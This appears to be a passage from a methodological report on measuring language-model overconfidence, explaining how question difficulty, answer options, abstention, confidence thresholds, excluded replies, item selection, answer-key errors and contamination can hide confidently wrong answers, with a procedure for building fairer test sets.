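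SciQ is the closest of these sets to the 50-item example, with four options and an average accuracy of 96%. Six of the seven models that did badly on the LSAT puzzles were underconfident on SciQ, but all seven were overconfident on the puzzles, by 41 points on average. A tester with only the SciQ results would have had no reason to expect that overconfidence.

The LSAT puzzles were easy for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, which each made only three errors on the 86 items. A set that reveals overconfidence in one model can therefore be nearly useless for another, and a tester can't judge difficulty by a question set's reputation or by how well people do on it.

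Chance can't explain these gaps. With 86 items and an accuracy of 36%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 5 points, while GPT-4o's overconfidence was nearly 50 points. But the comparison doesn't isolate difficulty, because the sets also differ in subject, number of options and the kind of reasoning they need. The researchers also cut the LSAT set from 230 items to 86 by keeping only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which may have changed how hard the set was.

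### A test that sets difficulty in advance

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. A typical question describes a 25-year-old American man. The model guesses how old he will be when he dies and gives the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other questions change the person's sex, their current age and the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A 20-year margin makes the question easy, especially if the person is already 80, while a 1-year margin makes it very hard.

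The researchers calculated the true probability of success from official US life tables. If the model guesses age $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, that probability is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. They used $p$ as the model's accuracy on the question. They defined difficulty as 1 minus the highest $p$ that any guess could achieve, so it doesn't depend on the model's answer.

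On the hardest questions, with a margin of 1 year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the 1-year margin to the 20-year margin, the true probability rose by 82 points and confidence rose by 46, a little over half as much. The imaginary judge at the start of this section followed nearly the same rule.

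This design removes luck from the calculation because $p$ is a probability rather than a count of correct answers. A judge who always reported the true probability would have no overconfidence at any level of difficulty, so Merkle's perfectly calibrated judge would not show the effect here.

Some models came close to that standard. For each model, the researchers estimated how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls in step with rising difficulty, and a coefficient of 1 means that confidence hardly changes.

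| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

The average was 0.17 for the five models marketed as "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.73 for the other six. Since the models guessed about equally well, the differences come mainly from how they assigned confidence. GPT-4o was overconfident by only 5 points overall because its underconfidence on easy questions offset much of its overconfidence on hard ones.

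Random errors can still bias LifeEval results near the ends of the scale. A true probability of 9.6% is close to zero, so errors will tend to raise reported confidence. But the effect of plausible errors is too small to explain the models' reports. Suppose a judge's unbiased confidence is 9.6% and each report includes normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.03, the top of the range estimated for people. If the judge reports any value below zero as zero, mean confidence rises to about 13%, but the models reported 34.2%. Near the top of the scale, the same noise would lower 92.0% to about 88%, but the models reported 80.5%.

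So LifeEval largely answers the statistical objection. In these models, the effect was too large to be a by-product of noisy scores or the limits of the scale, and it was much weaker in some models than in others. The experiment doesn't show why the weaker models' confidence responded so little.

The low coefficients also call for some caution, because models may have memorised the life tables. The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, look for signs of this in the written reasoning. It found strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific values from the tables in about 71% of their responses. When the researchers kept only responses without such evidence, the averages for the two groups barely changed. But only 45 responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro remained, too few to show how those models would do without the tables.

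LifeEval also probably makes difficulty easier for models to judge than a knowledge test does, because each question states the margin. A knowledge question often gives no such clue, and a model with a false belief may have no reason to find the question difficult. Confidence could respond even less to difficulty on knowledge tests, although LifeEval can't test this.

### What the easiest items would have shown

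The models in that study all have successors, which might show a smaller effect, since the reasoning models did better. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* provides some evidence on models from 2026. It is a preprint by a single author, Luis Sánchez of the company Toryx. In its small test, six models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. They wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

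Sánchez labelled each question with the number of linked facts that a model had to look up, from two to five. In the "clean" condition, the six models received only the documents they needed. All of them answered every two-fact question correctly, but their accuracy on five-fact questions ranged from 55% to 86%.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, is the most useful case because its stated confidence was at least 90% for all 123 answers in this condition. Every wrong answer therefore counted as confidently wrong at the 90% threshold.

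| Steps | Questions | Answers | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| Three | 9 | 27 | 2 |
| Four | 17 | 51 | 12 |
| Five | 7 | 21 | 7 |

If Sánchez had used only the easy, two-step questions, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no confidently wrong answers. On the full set it had 21, with a mean confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%. The model stated high confidence just as readily on the two-step questions, but none of its answers to them were wrong.

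The two-step questions also couldn't have distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from a better calibrated model. In the clean condition, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its mean confidence on these was 94.5%, and 94.8% were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 15.6 points in the same range. Both models would have given zero confidently wrong answers on the two-step questions, as would the other four models at any threshold, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as in the case described earlier.

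The upper bound on the error rate would have given some warning, but only if it was calculated with the right sample size. Treating the 24 answers as independent gives a bound of about 12%. Since they came from eight questions asked three times each, it is safer to count eight trials, which gives 31%. Even that bound would apply only to other two-step questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong on a third of its answers to five-step questions.

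The models' wrong answers often had high confidence in the harder "buried" condition too, where the models had to find the relevant documents among many others. The earlier figure, that 72% of wrong answers had confidence of 80 or above, comes from this condition. Even under the revised grading, about half of the errors would count as confidently wrong at that threshold. A test that produced a reasonable number of errors like these would be unlikely to find zero confidently wrong answers.

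The exact counts are less certain than the pattern. The automatic grader searched each response for the expected wording, and its main fault was rejecting correct answers written differently, such as a date in another format. Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions were defective. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 errors may therefore have been correct answers. The results may not carry over directly to multiple-choice questions, where a model can reach the right answer by guessing or ruling out the other options.

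The number of steps in a question is only the designer's estimate of its difficulty, and that estimate can be wrong for a particular model. The same preprint includes a quiz in which six models read values from images of charts. Five got all 34 one-step questions right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 11 of the 34 wrong, even though it got 93% of the two-step questions right. Its mean confidence over the whole quiz was 97.8%.

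## Whether the answer format prevented confident errors

Even with hard items, a test can record zero confidently wrong answers from a badly overconfident model, for any of several reasons. The listed options can lead the model to the right answer on an item it would otherwise have got wrong, and an "I don't know" option lets it skip items it is unsure about. The threshold for counting an answer as confident may be higher than any confidence the model reports, or the tester may discard confidently wrong replies before counting.

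### Choosing from a list

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives an example of a confident error. Asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a language model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses the same question with four options: Linus Pauling, "Michael Sugeno", Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. A model can't answer Hinton here, and it can rule out Golden Gate without knowing anything about the award.

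Even blind guessing raises the score. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest among four options, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

With four options per question, a model that knows 35% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would get about 51% right on average. Its confidence in the chosen answer would also be at least 25%, because the most probable of four options can't have a lower probability than that.

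Chhikara measured the effect of answer options by giving nine models the same questions in two forms. The models wrote their own answers in one form, and in the other they chose from the right answer and three distractors (plausible wrong options) written by GPT-4o-mini. They stated their confidence in both forms. The questions came from SimpleQA (4,326 difficult factual questions), FaVIQ (2,922 questions of moderate difficulty) and TriviaQA (1,000 easier ones).

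The table gives averages over the nine models. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, so an ECE of 0.70 means an average gap of 70 percentage points.

| Question set | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | ECE without options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 11.9% | 53.1% | 0.699 | 0.266 |
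| FaVIQ | 42.6% | 68.7% | 0.477 | 0.185 |
| TriviaQA | 78.9% | 87.4% | 0.130 | 0.074 |

Adding answer options to the two harder sets lowered ECE by about as much as it raised accuracy, which suggests that the models' confidence changed little and accuracy rose to match it. GPT-4o is the clearest case, with accuracy on SimpleQA rising from 35.1% to 73.4% and ECE falling from 0.450 to 0.037. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so GPT-4o's mean confidence was at most 80% without options and at least 70% with them. A tester who saw only the version with options would call GPT-4o well calibrated, although it was overconfident by up to 45 points without them.

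Guessing explains less than half of GPT-4o's gain. The formula predicts 51% accuracy, and the other 22 points must come from recognising the right answer or eliminating wrong ones. Wrong answers fell from about 2,465 to 1,149, so the number of confidently wrong answers would have more than halved even if the share of errors made with confidence had not changed.

Adding answer options doesn't always improve calibration. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083 with options and GPT-4-turbo's from 0.025 to 0.048, although both models became more accurate. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence on questions that were already easy. That can't fully explain GPT-4o's result, because it got 95.5% of the items right with options. Even complete certainty in every answer would have made it overconfident by only 4.5 points, so at least 3.8 points of its 8.3-point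 ECE must come from underconfidence.

Distractors can also mislead a model. Llama 3.1 8B got 57 TriviaQA items right only when it didn't see the options, though it got 119 right only when it did. The choice of distractors may matter too. Kumaran and colleagues also built their items from SimpleQA, but another model wrote their distractors, and GPT-4o got 63.7% of those items right. The ten-point difference from Chhikara's result is too large to be due to chance, though the two studies also used different prompts.

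All nine models Chhikara tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Any model can gain from guessing among the options, but a model that already knows most of the answers gains less.

A tester can check for this effect by asking some of the same questions without the answer options. If accuracy falls sharply and confidently wrong answers appear, the options helped prevent such errors in the original test. The original result may still hold for exam-style use, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles open questions.

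### Declining to answer

Models rarely abstain on a multiple-choice question unless the tester gives them a way to. In Chhikara's study, GPT-4o declined or evaded 7.9% of SimpleQA questions when it had no answer options, but only 0.02% when it had four. When Kumaran and colleagues added a fifth option for abstaining, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of their questions.

GPT-4o was tested on the same 1,000 items with and without a fifth option that let it abstain. When it had to choose an answer, it got 637 right and 363 wrong. With the fifth option, it got 300 right and 134 wrong and abstained on 566. The prompt encouraged abstention with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

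*Coverage* is the share of items that the model answers, which was 43.4% in this case. If $\kappa$ is coverage and $a$ is now accuracy among the answered items, the count from the start of the report becomes

$$K_t = n \times \kappa \times (1-a) \times h_t.$$

A model can lower its error count by answering fewer items, without becoming more accurate or more careful with its confidence. When GPT-4o abstained on 566 items, its accuracy on the items it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If it had abstained on the same number at random, it would have made about 158 errors on the rest. Answering fewer items therefore accounts for about 90% of the drop from 363 errors to 134.

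GPT-4o tended to abstain when it was unsure. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option when it had to answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of items. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, but the change was gradual. Their fitted curve implies that it abstained on nearly 80% of items at 50% confidence and about a third at 90%. Abstention can therefore remove some confident errors as well as low-confidence ones.

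Another experiment tested whether confidence causes abstention. The researchers changed the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B model along a direction that distinguished its high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Wrong answers rose from about 14% of all items to 43%, although accuracy among answered items fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The change would therefore have been obvious from coverage, the share of items answered, but barely visible from accuracy among answered items.

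Coverage also depends on the model and the instructions. Abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models in the main analysis, and the researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of items. In a separate test, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of items until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

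GPT-4o applied the thresholds more cautiously than the instructions required. When its rescaled confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. A tester who tells a model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure therefore can't assume that it will answer exactly those questions where its confidence is at least 90%.

Sensible abstention is also weak evidence of calibration, because a model can choose well which questions to decline and still be overconfident on the ones it answers. Plaut and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found that chat models' answer probabilities were poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that abstaining when the highest probability was low still improved results.

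If the model can also abstain when people use it, a count of zero confidently wrong answers from a test that allowed abstention can describe the risk they face. To learn about the model's confidence more generally, the tester should report coverage (the share of questions the model answered) and ask the declined questions again without the option to abstain, collecting a confidence for each answer. If many of those answers are confidently wrong, abstention kept these errors out of the original count.

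### Thresholds the model rarely reaches

A high threshold can hide overconfidence in a model whose stated confidence never reaches it. Suppose two models each answer 200 items. Model A gets 80% right and has a mean confidence of 88.6%, so it is overconfident by 8.6 points. Model B gets 60% right and states 85% confidence for every answer, so it is overconfident by 25 points.

| Threshold | Model A: answers at or above | Model A: confidently wrong | Model B: answers at or above | Model B: confidently wrong |
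|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 200 | 40 | 200 | 80 |
| 80% | 180 | 32 | 200 | 80 |
| 90% | 140 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 80 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Model A's count of confidently wrong answers falls from 40 to 2 as the threshold rises, although its answers and confidences are the same in every row. Model B has twice as many as Model A at the 70% threshold and none at 90%. It gave no answer with confidence of 90% or higher, so its count at that threshold would be zero however many items it got wrong.

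Hard questions can produce many confident errors if models use the top of the confidence scale. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025), five models answered 300 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 69%, and on average 27% of the answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong. However, these questions tested forecasting rather than knowledge.

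A model can also report moderate confidence by default, regardless of the item. In the study by Michael and colleagues, o3's mean confidence was about 83% on both SciQ and BoolQ, although its error rate was about seven times as high on BoolQ. Its mean confidence fell to 54% on LifeEval, which states how precise each guess must be, so o3 could lower its confidence when the question made the difficulty clear.

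When models round their confidence, the number of confidently wrong answers can depend on whether the threshold itself is included. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the confidences from the ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from the reasoning models. All of GPT-4o's were multiples of 5%. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, then 88% and 92% both become 90%, and many answers fall exactly on a 90% threshold. In the table, Model A gave 60 answers at exactly 90%, of which 12 were wrong. It has 20 confidently wrong answers if the rule is "at or above 90%" and 8 if it is "above 90%".

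Some confidence scales are too coarse for a high threshold. Kumaran and colleagues asked models to state their confidence using ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. The top category runs from 90% to 100%, so nobody could apply a 95% threshold to the replies. But more detailed confidence isn't necessarily better calibrated. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small test, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated.

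Testers can also move answers across the threshold when they process the results. Michael and colleagues, for example, rescaled probabilities that did not add up to 1. If a model gives its chosen option 0.95 and the other three 0.10 each, dividing by the total of 1.25 lowers its confidence to 0.76.

The rescaling by Kumaran and colleagues had a larger effect. They used *temperature scaling*, which divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a constant to make extreme probabilities more moderate. The constant that worked best for GPT-4o was 4.1. If the model gave one of four options a probability of 99% and split the rest evenly, rescaling would reduce the 99% to about 57%. This correction is legitimate, since GPT-4o's original probabilities were much too high. But if no answers are confidently wrong after rescaling, that result applies only to the corrected probabilities, and the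 original ones could still have been overconfident.

To rule out this explanation, a tester should report how many answers reached the threshold and how many of those were wrong, then repeat the count at several lower thresholds. The tester should also report the model's original confidences alongside any rescaled values.

### Replies left out of the count

Some replies give no usable answer or confidence because the model refuses, reaches its output limit before finishing, or ignores the required format. Discarding these replies could hide errors, since they may come disproportionately from the items the model is most likely to get wrong.

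Michael and colleagues omitted 54 of roughly 80,000 replies. In these 54, the models hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". The researchers had not decided in advance how to score such replies and thought it improper to invent a rule after seeing the data. A hedged reply isn't a confidently wrong answer, so omitting it can't directly lower the number of confident errors. However, the omission removes evidence that the models sometimes detected their own uncertainty.

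They kept only items that all 11 models had answered in a usable form, and this rule had a much larger effect. One unreadable reply removed the item for every model, along with any confidently wrong answers the other ten had given to it. The easy SciQ set lost 5 of its 1,000 items, BoolQ lost 23%, and the LSAT logic puzzles lost 63%.

The study doesn't report how often each model was wrong on the missing puzzles, so the effect on overconfidence is unknown. But harder puzzles were plausibly more likely to have missing replies, because they often need longer reasoning. The researchers had to raise o3's length limit to fit its longer replies on sets like the LSAT puzzles.

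Exclusions matter most in short tests. *Confidence Bench* has only 100 multiple-choice questions, so excluding ten unreadable replies would remove a tenth of the test. A tester can instead keep these items and, if they have four options, treat each unreadable reply as a guess with 25% confidence. This keeps difficult items in the total and stops a model from improving its average by failing to give readable answers. But it can't reveal a confidently wrong answer, because 25% is below any threshold a tester would use to count an answer as confident.

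A range shows how much the missing replies could matter. Suppose the running example began with 55 items, and the tester dropped five because their replies were unreadable. If none of the five would have been confidently wrong, the count is 0 out of 55. If all five would have been, it is 5 out of 55, or 9%. The true figure is somewhere in that range. Asking the five items again in a simpler format might narrow it, but collecting more readable replies to other items would not reduce the uncertainty about these five.

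The table lists the signs of each problem and a way to check for it.

| Feature | Sign that it may explain the zero | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Listed options | Accuracy falls sharply or confident errors appear without the options | Ask a sample of the same items as open questions |
| Abstention | The model answers only some of the items | Report coverage, then ask the declined items again without the option to abstain |
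| Threshold and scale | Few or no answers reach the threshold, or many fall exactly on it | Report answers and errors at several thresholds, using the original confidences |
| Exclusions | Hard items are missing more often than easy ones | List every exclusion and recount with each missing reply as confidently wrong |

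## Choosing items that can reveal overconfidence

A good answer format and a sensible threshold don't help much if the model makes only two errors. The tester needs questions that the model gets wrong. One way to find them is to collect questions that other models have failed, but this can make almost any model look overconfident, even a calibrated one.

### How selecting failures creates overconfidence

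Suppose model A states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 items and gets 900 right, so it is calibrated. Model B also gets 900 right. The tester keeps only the 100 items that B got wrong. If A's errors have nothing to do with B's, A still gets 90 of those 100 right. But models often share mistakes, like the four models that all chose D on the same GPQA item. If both models have an error rate of $e$ and their errors have a correlation of $\varphi$, then the share of the remaining items that A gets wrong is

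$$e + \varphi(1-e).$$

A's confidence is still 90%, so the filter adds $\varphi(1-e)$ of apparent overconfidence. With an error rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.1 adds 9 percentage points, 0.3 adds 27 and 0.5 adds 45. The filter would affect a model less if the model's confidence dropped on items it is likely to miss, but no model can lower its confidence for mistakes it cannot predict.

### Random and selected questions

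Psychologists had the same problem when they studied people. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that much of the overconfidence in earlier studies came from how researchers chose the questions. They proposed that people who can't recall an answer rely on cues. For example, someone asked which of two West German cities is larger might choose the one with a football team in the top division. Among cities of more than 100,000 people, that cue was right for 91% of the pairs in which only one city had such a team.

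People who have learned roughly how well a cue works can state a realistic confidence, as long as the questions are typical. But quiz writers like questions where the usual cues mislead. For example, almost everyone wrongly picks New York when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north.

To test this idea, Gigerenzer and his colleagues listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and asked 80 students about all 300 pairs. The same students answered 50 general knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

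| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Accuracy at 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 selected questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points | 72.4% |
| 300 random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points | 90.8% |

On the random pairs, average overconfidence disappeared, but about 9% of the answers that students gave with certainty were still wrong. Underconfidence at lower confidence levels offset these errors in the average. So random sampling doesn't guarantee a low count of confidently wrong answers.

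A second experiment with 97 new students and a new draw of cities gave similar results. Overconfidence was 2 to 4 points on the random pairs and 14 to 16 on the selected questions.

But the selected questions were also much harder. When Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general knowledge questions, the overconfidence returned. They took this as evidence that selection caused the overconfidence, whatever the subject of the questions. However, picking hard pairs changes both selection and difficulty, and in 1992 Griffin and Tversky argued that difficulty alone could explain the original result.

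Juslin and colleagues addressed this dispute by comparing 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from random samples. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was about 9 points and 1 point, respectively. When they compared only sets of equal difficulty, with an average accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was 10 points for the selected sets and 5 for the random ones. Selection therefore seems to account for about half of the overconfidence at this level of difficulty, though this is a rough estimate because the studies also differed in other ways.

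### Two question sets filtered against models

Makers of tests for language models often deliberately choose questions that models get wrong, because they want tests that current models can't pass. For example, SimpleQA's question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models to each draft question and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4.

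This is a fairly mild filter, since a question could stay even if three of the four answers were right. But GPT-4o, a close relative of the models used for filtering, got only 38.2% of the final questions right. Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models to check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined to answer 35.0%, so they concluded that the set was probably hard for leading models generally. That is reasonable, but Claude could also have scored low because it makes some of the same mistakes as OpenAI's models.

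They also found that the models consistently overstated their confidence. The filter probably explains some of that overconfidence and some of the gap of up to 45 points that Chhikara found for GPT-4o on SimpleQA without answer options. Testing the same models on the rejected draft questions as well would show how much.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions with a stricter filter. According to Texas A&M (2026), the organisers tried every question on leading models and removed any that a model answered correctly. But the paper that introduced the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), explains that they left some questions in rather than filter more strongly. Early scores were still very low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for OpenAI's o1. When filtering pushes accuracy that close to zero, almost any confidence a model states will count as overconfidence.

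Scale AI, which maintains a leaderboard for the exam, reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This is like ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that this error was above 70% for most models. The table shows some of Scale AI's figures from February 2026, taken from Wikipedia's article on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The error rates are calculated from the accuracies.

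| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 54.1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 65.6% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 68.4% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 75.6% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 94.3% | 83% |

A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error about equal to its error rate. Gemini's calibration error is far lower than Llama's but only 4 points below its own error rate, so most of its apparent advantage seems to come from answering more questions correctly. The calibration errors of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro are about 20 points below their error rates, which suggests that they lowered their confidence more on questions they got wrong. Comparing calibration error with error rate is more useful than looking at calibration error alone, because the filter raises calibration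 error for every model that shares mistakes with the ones used for filtering.

### A procedure for building the set

A tester can get enough errors without selecting failures by choosing hard *topics* and then drawing items from them at random.

1. Define the domain and list the topics, sources or objects that the items will come from.
2. Draw a few dozen items from each topic and pilot them on several models from different developers, leaving out the target model.
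3. Sort the topics into difficulty bands by the pilot models' accuracy, such as above 90%, 70–90% and 40–70%.
4. Draw new items at random from each band for the real test, and keep them even if they look too easy or too hard.
5. Check the answer key.
6. Fix the items, prompt, threshold and rules for exclusions before the target model sees anything, and keep the items private.

For example, the domain could be the populations of towns in 12 countries. Each item would list four random towns from one country, and the model would pick the one with the most inhabitants. Census figures would provide the answer key. In the pilot, models might get 95% of the items right for France and 60% for Kazakhstan. The tester would then draw new towns from both countries. Some of the Kazakh items would be easy, but the tester would keep them because removing them would bring back the selection problem.

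Drawing new towns for each item also avoids a weakness in the design Gigerenzer and his colleagues used. Their 300 pairs came from only 25 cities, so each city appeared in 24 questions, and one false belief about a city could cause several errors.

If the tester sorts individual items instead of topics, the hardest band will contain the items that the pilot models happened to miss, and a calibrated model may look overconfident on those items. The tester can still use the bands to find where errors occur, but should calculate overconfidence from the whole random sample.

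The bands also help in deciding how many items to use. In a band where the model gets 70% of the items right, about 100 items would produce the 29 errors needed for the 10% bound calculated earlier.

### Measured difficulty and the model's own ratings

Asking the target model which items are hard would take less work, but this approach proved unreliable in one experiment. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, which were not multiple-choice. In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between these ratings and accuracy was only −0.185.

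| Model's rating of the problem | Accuracy | Never solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter (1.0–4.0) | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| Second quarter (4.2–6.5) | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| Third quarter (6.6–7.5) | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter (7.6–9.5) | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems, but they got a third of the ones they rated easiest wrong. A tester who used only items that the model rated as hard would leave out many of these unexpected errors. The model would be most likely to lower its confidence on the remaining items, so it would be easier to get zero confidently wrong answers.

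Measured accuracy separated the problems much better. Across all the models, it ranged from 0.3% on the hardest problem to 98.7% on the easiest.

The experiment also suggests that adding an irrelevant passage can make an item harder without changing its key. Akimitsu added one to each problem, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The loss was 17.6 points for the problems that models had rated easiest and 6.1 for those they had rated hardest. Part of that difference arises because accuracy can't fall on problems that a model never solves. On average, the models rated the altered versions as slightly easier, by 0.18 points, but this result was only marginally significant (p = .071). The experiment doesn't measure overconfidence directly, because a difficulty rating isn't the same as confidence in an answer.

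### Checking the answer key

Mistakes in the answer key matter most when a model is nearly always right. Suppose the key marks a model wrong on 20 of 1,000 items, but on 15 of those the model is right and the key is wrong. Three quarters of the model's apparent errors are then mistakes in the key. If the model was confident in those answers, the tester would count 15 correct answers as confidently wrong. Sánchez's regrading, described earlier, shows that this can happen in practice.

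Answer keys can be wrong even after careful checking. Questions entered SimpleQA only if two people independently gave the same answer and their sources came from at least two websites. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and his colleagues reviewed the 56 by hand and found that the grader had made 15 mistakes and the third person 13. The other 28 questions, about 3% of the sample, were faulty. Some were ambiguous, some had more than one right answer, and for others reputable sources disagreed.

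At that rate, a 50-item test would contain 1.5 faulty items on average. The model in the 50-item example made only two errors, so faulty items could account for both.

Selecting items that a model fails also concentrates these faults. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 draft items have a wrong key and that a model gets 90% of the other 970 right. If the tester keeps only the items marked wrong, the set will contain 97 real failures and up to 30 items with wrong keys. The share of items with wrong keys rises from 3% to as much as 24%.

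This may have contributed to the problems with Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly replicated the finding, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* on Wikipedia. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrects faulty items and compares the accuracy and calibration error of eight models on the original and revised sets, which helps separate overconfidence from mistakes in the answer key.

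A count of zero confidently wrong answers needs checking too, because an error in the answer key can cause a wrong answer to be marked right. The tester should check by hand every answer marked wrong and a random sample of the confident answers marked right. Checking only the answers marked wrong can improve a model's score but never worsen it.

### Items the model saw in training

*Contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers can be confident and right on every item, but those results don't show how it behaves on questions it hasn't seen. If a model scores 98% on a set where 3% of the keys are clearly wrong, it must have matched some of the wrong keys, and memorisation is one possible reason.

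Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that people could answer by searching the web. It also has a private set of questions, so that a much higher score on the public ones can reveal a leak. Akimitsu published the design, grading rules and results of the economics experiment but withheld the problems and solutions. Researchers can request these if they agree not to republish them or train models on them.

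In the procedure above, the pilot and the real test use different items, so the pilot doesn't expose the final set to the companies that run the pilot models. But the target model's developer will still receive the items during the test. A tester who wants to reuse the set should check how the developer handles that data, or draw new items each time.

Contamination is hard to rule out for a question set that has been public for years. The tester can write new items on the same topics and compare results. If accuracy is much lower on the new items while confidence stays the same, the model's lack of confidently wrong answers on the old set probably depended on memorised answers.

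### Items designed to create uncertainty

Testers can also create errors by removing the correct option. Tahermazandarani and colleagues did this with 500 four-option medical questions, replacing the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Any other choice was then wrong. The table shows how many wrong answers four of their five models gave with confidence above 80% on the original and modified questions, calculated from the published rates. It omits LLaMA-3 because its published figures contradict each other.

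| Model | Original: wrong answers | Original: confidently wrong | Removed: wrong answers | Removed: confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 17 (20%) | 404 | 93 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 108 | 90 (83%) | 309 | 214 (69%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 147 | 124 (84%) | 316 | 212 (67%) |
| Mistral 7B | 251 | 249 (99%) | 381 | 380 (100%) |

The percentages show the share of each model's wrong answers that were confident. GPT-5's Unsafe Confident Error Rate rose from 3.4% to 18.6% of all items mainly because it made more errors. The share of its errors that were confident hardly changed. GPT-5 was underconfident by about 2 points on the original questions, where its mean confidence was 81%, and overconfident by 50 points on the altered ones, where its mean confidence was still 69%.

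That 50-point gap isn't a fair estimate of GPT-5's overconfidence on ordinary medical questions. Most multiple-choice tests include a right answer, so a model can reasonably assume one of the options is correct. The replacement option is also misleading, because the question still contains all the information it had before. A model that knows the answer but can't find it in the list might reject "insufficient information" as false. "None of these options is correct" would be a better replacement. A tester should also mix altered and unaltered items, so that the new option is sometimes wrong, and report the results for each type separately.

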